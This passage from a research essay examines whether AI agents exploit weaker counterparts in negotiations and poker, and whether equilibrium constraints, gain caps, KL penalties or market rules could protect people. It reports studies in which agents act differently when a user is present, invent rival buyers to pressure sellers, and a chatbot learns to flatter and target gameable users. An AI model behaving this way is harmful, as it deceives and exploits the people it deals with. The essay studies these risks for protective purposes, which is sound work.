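These results may be compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. A buyer's maximum price gives the seller a single number to aim for, while a list of priorities is useful only to an agent that can plan trades over several turns. Cosentino and colleagues also found that the final price depended far more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. This fits the way Zhu's sellers seized on a disclosed budget. But the main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1. Both models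 date from 2025, and newer ones may plan better.

Agents also seem to make poor use of bargaining power. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, with each model playing both sides. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People in the same situation typically settle at $230,000. The researchers then gave one side or both a strong or weak alternative to the deal, and little or much time pressure. The table shows the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had information about the house and the local market.

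| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

If the models used their bargaining power, a strong seller would get a higher price than a weak one. Three of the models reached the same price in both cases, and o4-mini got a higher price when the seller was weak. Shah and colleagues conclude that these models mostly ignore leverage, and the experiment found little sign of tailoring. It can't show the effect of a capability gap, because the same model played both sides. It is also weaker evidence of how larger models behave.

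Descriptions of individual customers may not help much either. In *PrefBench*, Lei (2026) gave language models public descriptions of simulated buyers and asked them to sell each buyer a set of car options. The models closed more than 99% of the deals, but even the best one earned barely more than a seller that acted at random, and much less than a simple rule for gradually lowering the price. However, these models were not trained for the task. As with the poker agents, a model that earns money by reading its customers might become much better at it.

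### How models treat people and other AIs

In Kim's guessing game, most models changed their play when told that the other players were people and not AIs. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made models work out their opponent's sophistication from its behaviour. GPT-5 played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three programs, which reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. It adjusted its depth of reasoning to each program and did better than the human participants.

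In a second game, the model played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that anticipated how the employee would react to it. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less at first, but matched people when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. So a model may be better at predicting its counterpart than its ordinary play suggests.

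*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) supports the rock-paper-scissors result. They searched automatically for short programs that reproduce a player's choices, and concluded that leading models can play this game more deeply than people. But Zhang and Sarkar found that models often misjudged an opponent's depth from a record of its past moves. Playing the opponent and seeing each round's result may be easier than interpreting such a record.

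The kind of game may also matter. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* reports that agents keep the same depth of reasoning throughout a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. People usually contribute less as the rounds go by, but these agents don't revise their beliefs about the other players.

There is good evidence that some models can adapt to an opponent's sophistication in a simple game. The bargaining experiments don't test this part of selective exploitation. But GPT-5 was trying to beat every program, as the game required, so its adaptation doesn't show that it would charge an inexperienced customer more.

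People also treat AIs differently, usually to the AI's disadvantage. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave out the third. All the players were human, but some were labeled as AI to the others. In mixed groups, these players earned about 18% less per round. Their opponents offered them less from the start and left them out of more deals. Telling participants that the AI was acting for a person hardly changed the gap.

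A user who sends an agent to bargain may therefore do worse even if the agent is as skilled as they are. People played every part in the study by Godazgar and colleagues, so the label caused the difference in earnings. Researchers could use similar labels to find out how an AI seller treats novices.

An agent may also become more aggressive for reasons unrelated to its counterpart. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that could consult a simulated user during a negotiation with agents that had only written instructions. Across seven games and eight recent models, the agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. They also mistreated the other side about twice as often, for instance by inventing rival buyers to create urgency. This mistreatment didn't raise their earnings, and it persisted even when the user sent only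 neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you". An experiment on whether agents tailor their behaviour to the counterpart needs to keep the user's involvement constant, or it may mistake this effect for tailoring.

### Language models at poker

Poker should make it easier to see whether general-purpose models exploit weak play, but the best-known test doesn't measure this. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium. The table shows their losses, corrected for lucky cards. The GPT-5.5 results come from Wizwand's leaderboard *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* (May 2026), and one of them uses *PokerSkill* (2026), a rule-based aid for language models.

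| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |
| Folding whenever possible | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill | 5.7 |

GPT-4 lost more than it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.3 lost slightly less than a former champion program. For comparison, strong poker professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

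GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents, so the models lose only through gifts, which are mistakes that lose chips even against equilibrium play. Provost and colleagues found that the models also vary their play too little, which lets an observant opponent guess their cards, but GTO Wizard AI doesn't exploit this. A model can therefore do well on this benchmark and still be very exploitable. The benchmark also treats each hand as independent and always uses the same strong opponent, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognise a weak one.

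Tournaments between models do provide weak opponents. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents its poker event as a test of adapting to different playing styles. GPT-5.2 won the most in that event and also came first in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, where 17 models played 20,000 hands at tables of ten. But we can't tell from either ranking whether a model adapted to its opponents or just played a good fixed strategy. The same is true of Grok 4's large wins.

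Agents that explicitly model their opponents can show the pattern expected of selective exploitation, with larger gains against weaker players. In a thesis at NYU Shanghai, Li (2026) built a poker agent that estimates its opponent's habits and shifts between cautious and exploitative play. It didn't beat Slumbot, a strong poker bot, but it won much more than Slumbot did from opponents whose play was far from equilibrium.

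### How to separate tailoring from a capability gap

The earlier test for selective exploitation also works for bargaining. Suppose an AI agent is selling a phone and always knows that the buyer would pay up to $200. The buyer is scripted and always makes the same three offers in the same words. Only the seller's note about the buyer changes. It describes an experienced trader or a first-time buyer, or it is blank.

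The researchers then compare the seller's next offer under each note. A seller that is merely skilled would ask for the same price each time. If it asks the first-time buyer for more than it asks when the note is blank, it is exploiting inexperience. If it asks for less, it is tailoring its price in the novice's favour, like the sellers in the car negotiations. Without the fixed $200, the seller might base its price on a guess that novices have larger or smaller budgets.

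Sellers don't get such notes about real customers. In a second version, the script could make the same offers but word them confidently or hesitantly. Alternatively, the seller could look up the buyer's past deals, much as models looked up past moves in Zhang and Sarkar's experiment.

The experiment would need many more runs than Huang and colleagues' three per condition. If the seller's offers typically vary by $20 from one conversation to the next, it would take about 250 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of $5. Running that many would be cheap with AI agents on both sides.

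Scripted conversations can't show how much weaker buyers would lose over a whole negotiation. For that, weak and strong agents could bargain with the same seller under two conditions. In one, the seller reads the buyer's messages as written. In the other, an intermediary rewrites them in a uniform style and leaves the offers unchanged. The seller's own messages reach the buyer unaltered in both, so it can be equally persuasive. Then

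effect of style cues = (extra price weak buyers pay with original messages) − (extra price they pay with rewritten messages).

Suppose weak buyers pay $20 more than strong ones when the seller sees their original messages, and $12 more when it sees the rewritten ones. The seller's response to the buyers' writing would then account for $8 of the gap. The remaining $12 would include the effect of the capability gap and any tailoring the seller does based on the offers, since a poor opening offer can also reveal a novice.

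Researchers should run these tests on the same seller before and after training it to maximise profit from a mix of weak and strong buyers. Before this training, the seller may not treat weak and strong buyers differently because it has never been rewarded for doing so, but the company that deploys it may well introduce that reward.

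## Would holding an agent to equilibrium play protect weaker people?

Holding an agent to equilibrium play would protect weaker people from some of their mistakes in two-player zero-sum games such as poker, but would protect them much less in bargaining or conversation. An equilibrium constraint requires an agent to play an equilibrium strategy, or stay within a set distance of one, whoever it faces. An agent bound to one fixed equilibrium strategy has no reason to estimate anyone's skill. But it still wins whatever people lose through their own errors, and in a sale the equilibrium price may itself be unfair.

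Researchers have proposed constraints of this kind, mostly for reasons other than protecting weaker people. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that once AI agents shop for people, it matters whether their combined behavior makes markets stable and predictable, and treats Nash equilibrium as the natural benchmark for this. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a statistical monitor that detects departures from equilibrium, for systems whose safety and compliance depend on equilibrium play. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, come closest to addressing the problem of weaker counterparts. They warn that safety training aimed at a single model doesn't stop it from taking advantage of weaker opponents, and train models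 with a penalty meant to push them toward equilibrium.

A developer could also hide signs of weakness from the agent, cap what it gains from each person, or penalise it for deviating from a reference policy.

### Play an equilibrium strategy

The constraint is

exploitability(σ) ≤ ε,

where σ is the agent's strategy and ε is 0 for exact equilibrium play. In Kuhn poker, the first player has a whole family of strategies that satisfy it with ε = 0. They differ in a number a between 0 and 1/3. The player opens with a bet on a fraction a of Jacks and 3a of Kings, and never opens with a bet on a Queen. After checking a Queen and facing a bet, the player calls with probability 1/3 + a. At a = 0, this is the simple strategy that never bets first.

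Suppose the second player always folds a Queen to a bet. When the second player holds the Queen, the first player bets a Jack with weight a and a King with weight 3a. If the second player folds, the first player wins 1 chip in both cases, for a weighted total of a + 3a = 4a. If the second player calls, the first player loses 2 chips with the Jack and wins 2 with the King, for a total of −2a + 6a, which is also 4a. So against any of these strategies, always folding the Queen loses no more chips on average than calling.

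Now suppose the second player folds Queens correctly but always calls a bet with a Jack. Only a King ever bets into a Jack, and it does so with probability 3a. The call then costs one extra chip. Since one deal in six gives the players these cards, the mistake costs 3a/6 = a/2 a hand, and the first player averages

−1/18 + a/2.

This is −1/18, the ordinary value of the game, when a = 0, and +1/9 when a = 1/3. The same novice therefore loses nothing extra to an equilibrium player who uses a = 0, but loses an extra 1/6 of a chip per hand to one who uses a = 1/3.

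An agent that may choose a different value of *a* for each opponent can exploit people selectively while playing at equilibrium in every hand. It could play *a* = 1/3 against people who call with Jacks and *a* = 0 against everybody else. The gains from choosing an equilibrium this way can be large enough to matter. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) uses the "best Nash equilibrium" as a baseline and reports that safe exploitation search, a method for exploiting opponents at limited risk, often does worse than this baseline. A constraint meant to prevent selective exploitation would have to fix a single equilibrium in advance.

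However, no single value of a minimizes every opponent's losses. The table gives average winnings per hand over both seats against the seven bad opponents that Murgoci and colleagues used in training. The last column gives their figure for a perfect best response.

| Opponent | Equilibrium play, a = 0 | Equilibrium play, a = 1/3 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bets, folds to every bet | 0.111 | 0.222 | 1.000 |
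| Bets only Jacks | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.417 |
| Bets only Kings, calls far too often | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Bets and calls with everything | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| Maniac | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Nit | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Bets only Queens | 0.172 | 0.150 | 0.217 |

How much equilibrium play protects a person depends on the kind of mistake they make, not on how weak they are overall. It protects the nit and the maniac completely. The player who folds to every bet is the most exploitable in the group, but equilibrium play takes only 11% to 22% of what a best response would take from them. The player who bets only Queens would lose the least to a best response, but loses at least 69% of that amount to equilibrium play.

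Computer poker gives an idea of how much equilibrium play can win in a full-sized game. In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against four top professionals. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), report that it beat each of the four individually and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands overall. That margin is about three times what strong professionals usually win. They write that, to a first approximation, Libratus did not exploit its opponents. It did study their bets, and each night it picked the common bet sizes that its precomputed strategy handled least precisely and worked out game-theoretic replies to them. These repairs work against any opponent, so they don't count as tailoring.

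Beginners have little reason to feel safe with a program that can do this to professionals while making almost no attempt to find weaknesses. Tests of language models at poker suggest the same, since a program that never adjusted to its opponents won over eight times as much from GPT-4 as from GPT-5.3.

### What the training penalty measures

Arumugam and colleagues' method shows how a constraint described in terms of weaker opponents can end up protecting only the agent. Their training objective is

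u − λₑ × e − λ_c × c − λₓ × x.

Here u is the agent's own average payoff against a pool of training opponents, and the λs are weights. The term e measures how much a pool of hostile opponents earns from the agent beyond a fair payoff. The other two terms penalise collusion and harm outside the deal, such as negotiations that break down. Arumugam and colleagues set the weights on those two terms to zero in Kuhn poker because the game is zero-sum. Neither remaining term counts a weak opponent's losses as a harm, and u rewards the agent for causing them.

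Their results fit this reading. After learning from examples of expert play, a small Gemma 4 model gave hostile opponents no advantage in Kuhn poker and averaged 0.000 a hand against the training pool. Training with the penalty raised its average to 0.249, and the hostile opponents still gained nothing. By comparison, an equilibrium player in the better seat earns only 1/18, or about 0.056, a hand against another equilibrium player. So the model learned to win more from its training opponents while fully meeting the safety standard. Arumugam and colleagues describe this as optimising payoff within equilibrium, but a score of zero against a handful of hostile strategies doesn't prove the model plays an exact equilibrium.

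The penalty still helps a weaker person whose own agent was trained with it, because stronger agents would find that agent harder to exploit. Arumugam and colleagues recommend testing such agents with human participants before deploying them in real markets.

Checking for equilibrium play is also difficult, because an agent can match the equilibrium frequencies without playing the equilibrium strategy. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had language models play matching pennies for 50 rounds and compared how often each side chose each action with the equilibrium frequencies. Two players who alternate between heads and tails match those frequencies exactly. In some of the matches, one player won every round while the measured distance from equilibrium was 0.00. An inspector therefore has to examine the strategy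 itself, including how it responds to earlier rounds.

### Hide the signs of weakness

A developer could instead require the agent to act the same way whatever it might have learned about the person:

σ(action | situation, record) = σ(action | situation), for every record.

In poker, the situation is the agent's cards and the betting so far in the hand, and the record is everything from earlier hands. At its best, this rule prevents selective exploitation by design, and nobody has to compute an equilibrium.

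Hiding the record doesn't stop the agent from profiting. Without it, the poker network that Murgoci and colleagues trained still won about half as much as before from weak Leduc players, and they point out that nothing in its training makes it play near equilibrium when the record is hidden. It plays a fixed policy shaped by the opponents it met in training. If most of them folded too often, it may bluff everyone, and people who fold too often would lose just as they did before.

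Hiding signs of weakness is much harder in conversation, because they are in the message the agent has to answer. Software could strip out a user's name, purchase history and past chats, and rewrite hesitant sentences in a neutral style. But a poor opening offer also reveals a novice, and the agent can't negotiate without seeing the offer. The chatbot that learned to target people who liked red shows that almost any detail may mark someone as a target.

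Hiding the signs also prevents the agent from using them to help. The larger models in Eshuijs and colleagues' study tended to treat users more carefully when a note described them as vulnerable, and deleting the note would remove the reason for that care. In the car negotiations, sellers who could see a buyer's priorities moved toward them, and the buyer did better. Education also depends on adapting to people. Bernasconi-de-Luca, Cacciamani and colleagues, in *Exploiting Opponents under Utility Constraints in Sequential Games* (2021), observe that learners give up on training games that are far too hard or far too easy for them. A tutor that can't tell beginners from experts will therefore lose some of both.

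A narrower version seems more promising, in which the part of a system that explains the product has access to the record but the part that sets prices does not. The design would still have to keep the two parts from passing information about the record to each other, even indirectly.

### Cap what the agent gains

A more direct limit compares what the agent gains from a person with what equilibrium play would have gained:

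u(σ, τ) ≤ u(σ*, τ) + m.

Here τ is the person's strategy, σ* is a fixed equilibrium strategy, u is the agent's average payoff, and m is a margin. In a zero-sum game, this is exactly a limit on the person's extra loss. None of the safe exploitation methods provides such a limit. The agent can always comply by playing σ*.

Bernasconi-de-Luca and colleagues have published an algorithm for a closely related limit. Their agent must keep the human's average payoff between a floor α and a ceiling β:

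α ≤ u_human(σ, τ) ≤ β, with probability at least 1 − δ.

After each game, the algorithm uses the moves it has seen to estimate a range of strategies that very probably includes the person's own. It then picks a profitable strategy from those that would keep the person between the two limits for every strategy in that range. Bernasconi-de-Luca and colleagues contrast this with safe exploitation, which guarantees the agent's payoff. They also prove that the agent's shortfall per game, compared with the best strategy it was allowed to use, shrinks toward zero.

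The limits are meant more to keep people engaged than to be fair. People stop playing against a program that beats them too often, and get bored with one they always beat. An operator could set the floor at the largest loss after which customers will still come back.

The method also assumes that the person plays by fixed probabilities and never learns, and it needs a lot of data. For a single decision seen t times, the published formula puts each probability within

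2.5 × √(ln(3/δ) / t)

of the observed frequency. With δ at 5%, that is about 51 percentage points after 100 observations, 16 after 1,000 and 5 after 10,000. Someone who plays for an evening will leave the agent knowing almost nothing for certain. The agent must then respect the floor for nearly every strategy the person might have, which leaves little room to exploit them, or little room to do anything.

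Kuhn poker shows how an agent can exceed the margin if its model of the person is wrong. Let σ* be the equilibrium strategy with a = 0, and let the margin be 0.05 chips a hand. Suppose the agent bluffs with a fraction b of its Jacks. If the person folds Queens to a bet but calls with Kings, the bluffs raise the agent's average by b/6 chips a hand, so the margin allows it to bluff with up to 30% of its Jacks. But if the person folds Kings too, the bluffs raise its average by 2b/3. At 30%, that is 0.2 chips a hand, four times the margin.

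A cap on the agent's own loss, like the budget that Li and Huang set, avoids this problem because the agent can check it without a model of the person. Bluffing with 30% of Jacks would cost the agent at most 0.1 chips a hand against any opponent. With a cap on gains, an error in that model harms the person, most of all when the person is weaker than the agent thought.

The agent would not need a model if it respected the margin for every strategy a person could have. It would then have to assume that people fold Kings, and could bluff with only 7.5% of its Jacks. This version can be checked by calculation in a small game, and it protects people well. But it keeps the agent so close to σ* that a developer might as well require σ*.

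An outside auditor who sees only the results would be in an even worse position. Luck moves the result of a single Kuhn hand by more than a chip in either direction, so the auditor would need over 4,000 hands with the same person to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 0.05 chips a hand. That figure holds only if the auditor already knows what equilibrium play would have won from this person, which again requires knowing how that person plays.

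### Penalise distance from a reference policy

All the rules so far say what the agent may or may not do. A penalty lets it do anything at a price. The agent maximises

u(π) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where π is its policy, π_ref is a reference policy, and β sets the price. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π, π_ref) = sum over actions of π(action) × ln(π(action) / π_ref(action)).

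Meta's Cicero, which reached human-level play in the board game Diplomacy in 2022, used a penalty like this to keep its planned moves close to those people would make. The approach works for conversation and for games too large to solve, because it needs only an example of acceptable behaviour. If honest human sellers wrote the example, the penalty grows as the agent's behaviour moves further from theirs.

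The trouble is that everyone's protection costs the agent the same, while weaker people are worth more to it. The policy that maximises the expression above chooses each action with a probability proportional to

π_ref(action) × exp(payoff / β).

Suppose the reference policy in Kuhn poker bluffs with 10% of Jacks, β is 0.5, and the agent has worked out how its opponent plays.

| Opponent's reply to a bet | Average gain from bluffing with a Jack | Jacks the agent bluffs with |
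|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 10% |
| Folds every Queen, calls with Kings | 0.5 | 23% |
| Folds everything | 2 | 86% |

The agent stays at the reference policy against an equilibrium player and moves further from it the more exploitable its opponent is. The penalty reduces exploitation, but the agent still exploits weaker opponents more. A larger β would help the player who folds every hand, but would also make the agent less able to adapt to anyone for good reasons.

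If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the penalty for taking that action is infinite, which amounts to an absolute prohibition. But language models give almost every sentence at least a tiny probability, so in practice their reference policies rule out very little.

A developer who watches only the average divergence from a reference policy may also miss selective exploitation. Suppose a chatbot's reference policy gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, and training raises this to 90% for the 2% of users who reward it. The divergence is about 3.8 for those users and zero for the rest, an average of 0.076. Raising harmful replies from 1% to about 7% for everybody would produce the same average.

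The choice of reference model matters as much as the size of the penalty. Arumugam and colleagues also penalise distance from a reference model, and theirs was trained to imitate expert strategies. In one negotiation game, that imitation had made the Gemma model so accommodating that hostile opponents' advantage over it rose from 0.06 to 6.03, so the penalty pulled the agent toward conceding too much. A reference model based on real salespeople might instead include the habit of charging novices more. A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the agent stays close to the reference model. Arumugam and colleagues used a stricter penalty for Kuhn poker than for their other games, but their Qwen model still went from giving hostile opponents no advantage to giving them one of 0.847 by the end of training.

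### When the equilibrium is the unfair outcome

In a single round of the ultimatum game, a receiver who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, since refusing leaves both sides with nothing. In the standard equilibrium, the sender anticipates this, offers the smallest amount possible, and keeps nearly everything.

A seller who names one final price is playing this game. In the phone example, with prices in whole dollars between the seller's $100 and the buyer's $200, the standard equilibrium is $199. A seller held to equilibrium play may charge that, while a kind seller who asks for $150 breaks the rule. A monitor that checks for departures from equilibrium would therefore flag the kind seller instead of the one charging $199.

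The four limits behave differently in this sale:

| Limit on the seller | What it allows | What an inspector must know |
|---|---|---|
| Play the standard equilibrium | $199 | Both sides' limits and the seller's strategy |
| Hide signs of weakness | Any price, including $199, if the seller would charge it whatever the buyer revealed | What information reaches the seller |
| Cap gains at the equilibrium level plus a margin | $199 | How this buyer would respond to each price |
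| Penalise distance from a reference policy | Usually close to the reference price, unless the extra profit outweighs the penalty | The reference policy and the size of the penalty |

The gain cap fails here only because of its baseline. It would protect the buyer if a regulator measured gains from the competitive price of $150. A floor on the buyer's own payoff would also work. Bernasconi-de-Luca and colleagues enforce this kind of floor, and their framework covers games that aren't zero-sum. But in both cases, fairness would come from a number that somebody chose, not from equilibrium play.

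### Several equilibria, or a bad one

The ultimatum game has many other Nash equilibria. Suppose the buyer is determined to refuse any price above $130, and the seller knows it. The seller does best to ask for $130, and the buyer does best to accept, so neither gains by changing alone. The same reasoning works for every price between $100 and $200. A rule that only requires an agent to play some Nash equilibrium therefore permits every division of the gains, and the side that is better at appearing stubborn will tend to get the division it prefers.

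Language models have shown a one-sided result of this kind. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had pairs of models play a game in which both players want to meet, but player A prefers the opera and player B prefers football. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. Eleven of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the opera, although player B knew that football would give it a higher payoff. The prompts always listed the opera first, so the order of the options may explain this result just as well as any advantage player A had. But the measured distance from equilibrium was close to zero for most of these pairs, so that measure did not show that the outcomes consistently favored one player.

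In other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is bad for everyone. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that three larger models always cooperated with each other in this game and earned 3 points a round each, while the smaller Llama-3-8B defected almost every time, as the equilibrium of a single round requires. When they paired it with any of the larger models, both sides ended up defecting and earned about 1 point a round each. They could also set the small model's chance of cooperating anywhere from 0 to 0.925 by fixing one quantity inside the network. A developer might therefore be able to enforce equilibrium play quite precisely in a model like this, but doing so would leave trusting partners worse off. The larger models' cooperation also depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and broke down when neutral labels replaced them.

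Some researchers who use equilibrium as a measure already say that it isn't a standard of good behaviour. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) studies a game whose equilibria include both a green transition and a tragedy of the commons, and uses Nash equilibrium only to check whether agents follow their incentives. Arumugam and colleagues add penalties beyond exploitability because a stable outcome can be harmful, and they give a cartel as an example.

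A different standard might avoid some of these outcomes. Ismail (2020), in *One for all, all for one*, proposes the optimin criterion. Players judge a possible agreement by the worst that could happen to them if the others either keep to it or break it in ways that profit themselves. An agreement qualifies if no alternative improves one player's worst case without lowering another's. The following game treats both players alike, so the table gives only one player's payoffs:

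| Player's own choice | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B | Other player chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 105 | 95 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 210 | 5 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose C, where each gets 5. The optimin agreement is for both to choose A, where each gets 100. Either player could gain 5 by switching to B, but the other would still get 100. Switching to C would leave the other with nothing, but the optimin criterion excludes that switch because the player who made it would lose 100. An agent held to equilibrium play would choose C and leave a trusting partner who chose A with nothing.

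In two-player zero-sum games, the optimin criterion gives the same answer as Nash equilibrium, so it wouldn't change anything in poker. It can rule out waste but not an unfair division, so it doesn't settle the price of the phone either. If the buyer will refuse any price above the agreed one, the seller can't profit by breaking the agreement, and every dollar that improves one side's worst case comes out of the other's. Both $101 and $199 therefore satisfy the criterion.

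### Conversations have no computed equilibrium

A developer who wants to hold an agent to equilibrium play needs a list of possible actions, what each side knows, and what every outcome is worth to both. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for a program to visit. But its rules are exact, and Libratus could approximate an equilibrium by grouping similar situations and solving the later parts of a hand in detail. Nobody has such a description of a conversation about whether to skip medication or buy an extended warranty. The value of each outcome to the user is the hardest part to specify, because the user may not learn it until months later.

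A simple payoff, chosen to make the problem solvable, can make harmful behavior an equilibrium. For the chatbot trained on ratings, a user's payoff might be defined as how much they enjoy the reply. A gameable user enjoys encouragement and rates it highly. The chatbot can't raise its rating by giving sound advice instead, and the user gains nothing by rating the reply lower. The manipulation is therefore an equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone.

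Some researchers apply the idea to language models by choosing a game they can define. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a contest in which two policies answer the same prompt and people's preferences between the answers decide the winner. At equilibrium, a policy wins at least half the time against any rival, and the survey interprets that policy as the aligned one. This approach has an advantage over maximising a single score because it doesn't assume that people's preferences fit on one scale. But the resistance to exploitation applies only against competing policies, and the user isn't a player in the game. The equilibrium policy will flatter users if the people who compare the answers prefer flattery.

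## Can the rules of an interaction protect its weaker participants?

Some rules protect weaker people by changing the interaction, whoever is on the other side. A regulator can ban a fee that mostly careless customers pay, a school district can stop rewarding strategic applications, and a poker site can hide its players' names. These rules are easier to apply than a requirement that an agent stick to equilibrium play, because nobody has to compute an equilibrium and often nobody has to judge who is weak. But each rule covers only one kind of interaction, and existing law does little for an adult who merely bargains badly.

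### Contracts that sort customers by naivety

Sellers exploited naive customers selectively long before they had AI, and they don't always need to work out who is naive. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, give the example of a casino visitor who wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6 for it. After the first game, however, the visitor would pay up to $5 for each of ten more. Sophisticated visitors foresee this change in themselves and naive ones don't. The casino offers everyone the same choice:

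- pay $6 a game, or
- play the first game free and get ten more for $49.99.

Naive visitors expect to play once, so they choose the free game. Then they want to carry on, and pay $49.99. Sophisticated visitors foresee this and choose to pay $6 a game instead, because at that price they will stop after one. Naive visitors pay more than eight times as much, and $43.99 more than they thought the games were worth when they arrived.

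Visitors reveal how naive they are by what they choose, so the casino doesn't have to judge them, and hiding signs of weakness from it would not protect them. In Eliaz and Spiegler's general model, the most naive customers bring in the most profit, while the relatively sophisticated ones all choose the same contract, which holds them to their original plan.

Whether the naive visitor has lost depends on whether we use the visitor's judgement when signing the contract or after the first game. After that game, the visitor would pay up to $50 for ten more, so $49.99 seems acceptable. Eliaz and Spiegler mainly use the earlier judgement, but point out that naive customers can sometimes gain by the later one.

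### When the seller knows who is naive

A seller with information about each customer can also make different offers to people according to how naive they seem. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) studies this practice, starting with a simple example of a bank that sets an account fee and a fee for each dollar of overdraft. Accounts and overdrafts cost the bank nothing to provide. An account with free overdrafts is worth $5 to every customer, and one without overdrafts is worth $3. If the overdraft fee is *a* dollars per dollar borrowed, customers plan to overdraw by 2 − *a* dollars. Naive customers overdraw by another $2 by mistake, for instance because they mistime a bill, and get no benefit from the extra borrowing.

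The table uses Heidhues and Kőszegi's formulas and assumes that half the customers are naive. It adds two rows for a regulator who bans the overdraft fee. Gains are relative to having no account. In cells with two figures, the first is for sophisticated customers and the second for naive ones.

| Market and offer | Overdraft fee per dollar | Account fee | Sophisticated customer's gain | Naive customer's gain | Bank's profit per customer |
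|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, one offer to all | $1 | $3.50 | 0 | −$2 | $5.50 |
| Monopoly, separate offers | 0 / $2 | $5 / $3 | 0 | −$4 | $6 |
| Monopoly, overdraft fee banned | 0 | $5 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| Competition, one offer to all | $1 | −$2 | $5.50 | $3.50 | 0 |
| Competition, separate offers | 0 / $2 | 0 / −$4 | $5 | $3 | 0 |
| Competition, overdraft fee banned | 0 | 0 | $5 | $5 | 0 |

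A monopoly bank that learns which customers are naive doubles their losses. They lose an extra $1 per customer on average, but the bank gains only 50 cents, because the higher fee also deters them from overdrafts they would have found useful.

In a competitive market, banks pay people to open accounts, making the account fee negative, because they want the income from naive customers' mistakes. If everyone gets the same offer, sophisticated customers collect this bonus too, which leaves them 50 cents better off than if nobody made mistakes. Separate offers end the subsidy, so both kinds of customer lose 50 cents and the banks earn no more.

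A rule that everyone must get the same offer would therefore cost sophisticated customers nothing in this example, and in a competitive market it would help them. But an inspector would have to check that the bank's offers don't depend on any sign of naivety, which is hard when almost any detail can be such a sign. Banning the overdraft fee is much easier to enforce, since the inspector only has to read the price list. In the competitive market, the ban leaves naive customers $1.50 better off than the same-offer rule would, but sophisticated customers lose their 50-cent subsidy.

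Equal offers don't help in every market. A car dealer can offer useless rust-proofing to every buyer, knowing that only the naive will accept. The dealer would make the same offer with or without information about the buyer, so hiding that information protects nobody. In another of Heidhues and Kőszegi's examples, careful phone customers give up useful calls to avoid extra charges. A company that knew exactly who was careful could let those customers call freely and charge only the careless ones. No useful calls would be lost, so separate offers can make a market more efficient. But Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that, in their model, separate offers never benefit some people without harming others.

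The evidence that firms do this is limited. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite one study in which lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated people, and another in which credit card companies sent less educated people offers with low introductory rates but high late fees. They consider these findings consistent with their theory but not conclusive. They also suggest that the complexity of the words in a person's emails may reveal naivety, and a language model that reads those emails could detect much more.

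Regulators can also restrict what a contract may contain. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* considers loans with a penalty that jumps sharply if the borrower delays even part of a repayment. Even borrowers who slightly overestimate their self-control choose such a loan, then delay and pay the penalty. They also borrow too much because they expect the loan to be cheap. Banning these jumps can leave people better off, and a regulator can enforce the ban without testing any borrower. The casino example suggests that such a ban might hurt skilled customers, who may rely on a strict contract to keep to their plans.

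### Rules that make honesty the best choice

Game theorists call a rule strategy-proof if telling the truth is a best choice for each participant, whatever the others do. Under such a rule, a weaker participant loses nothing by being unable to strategise.

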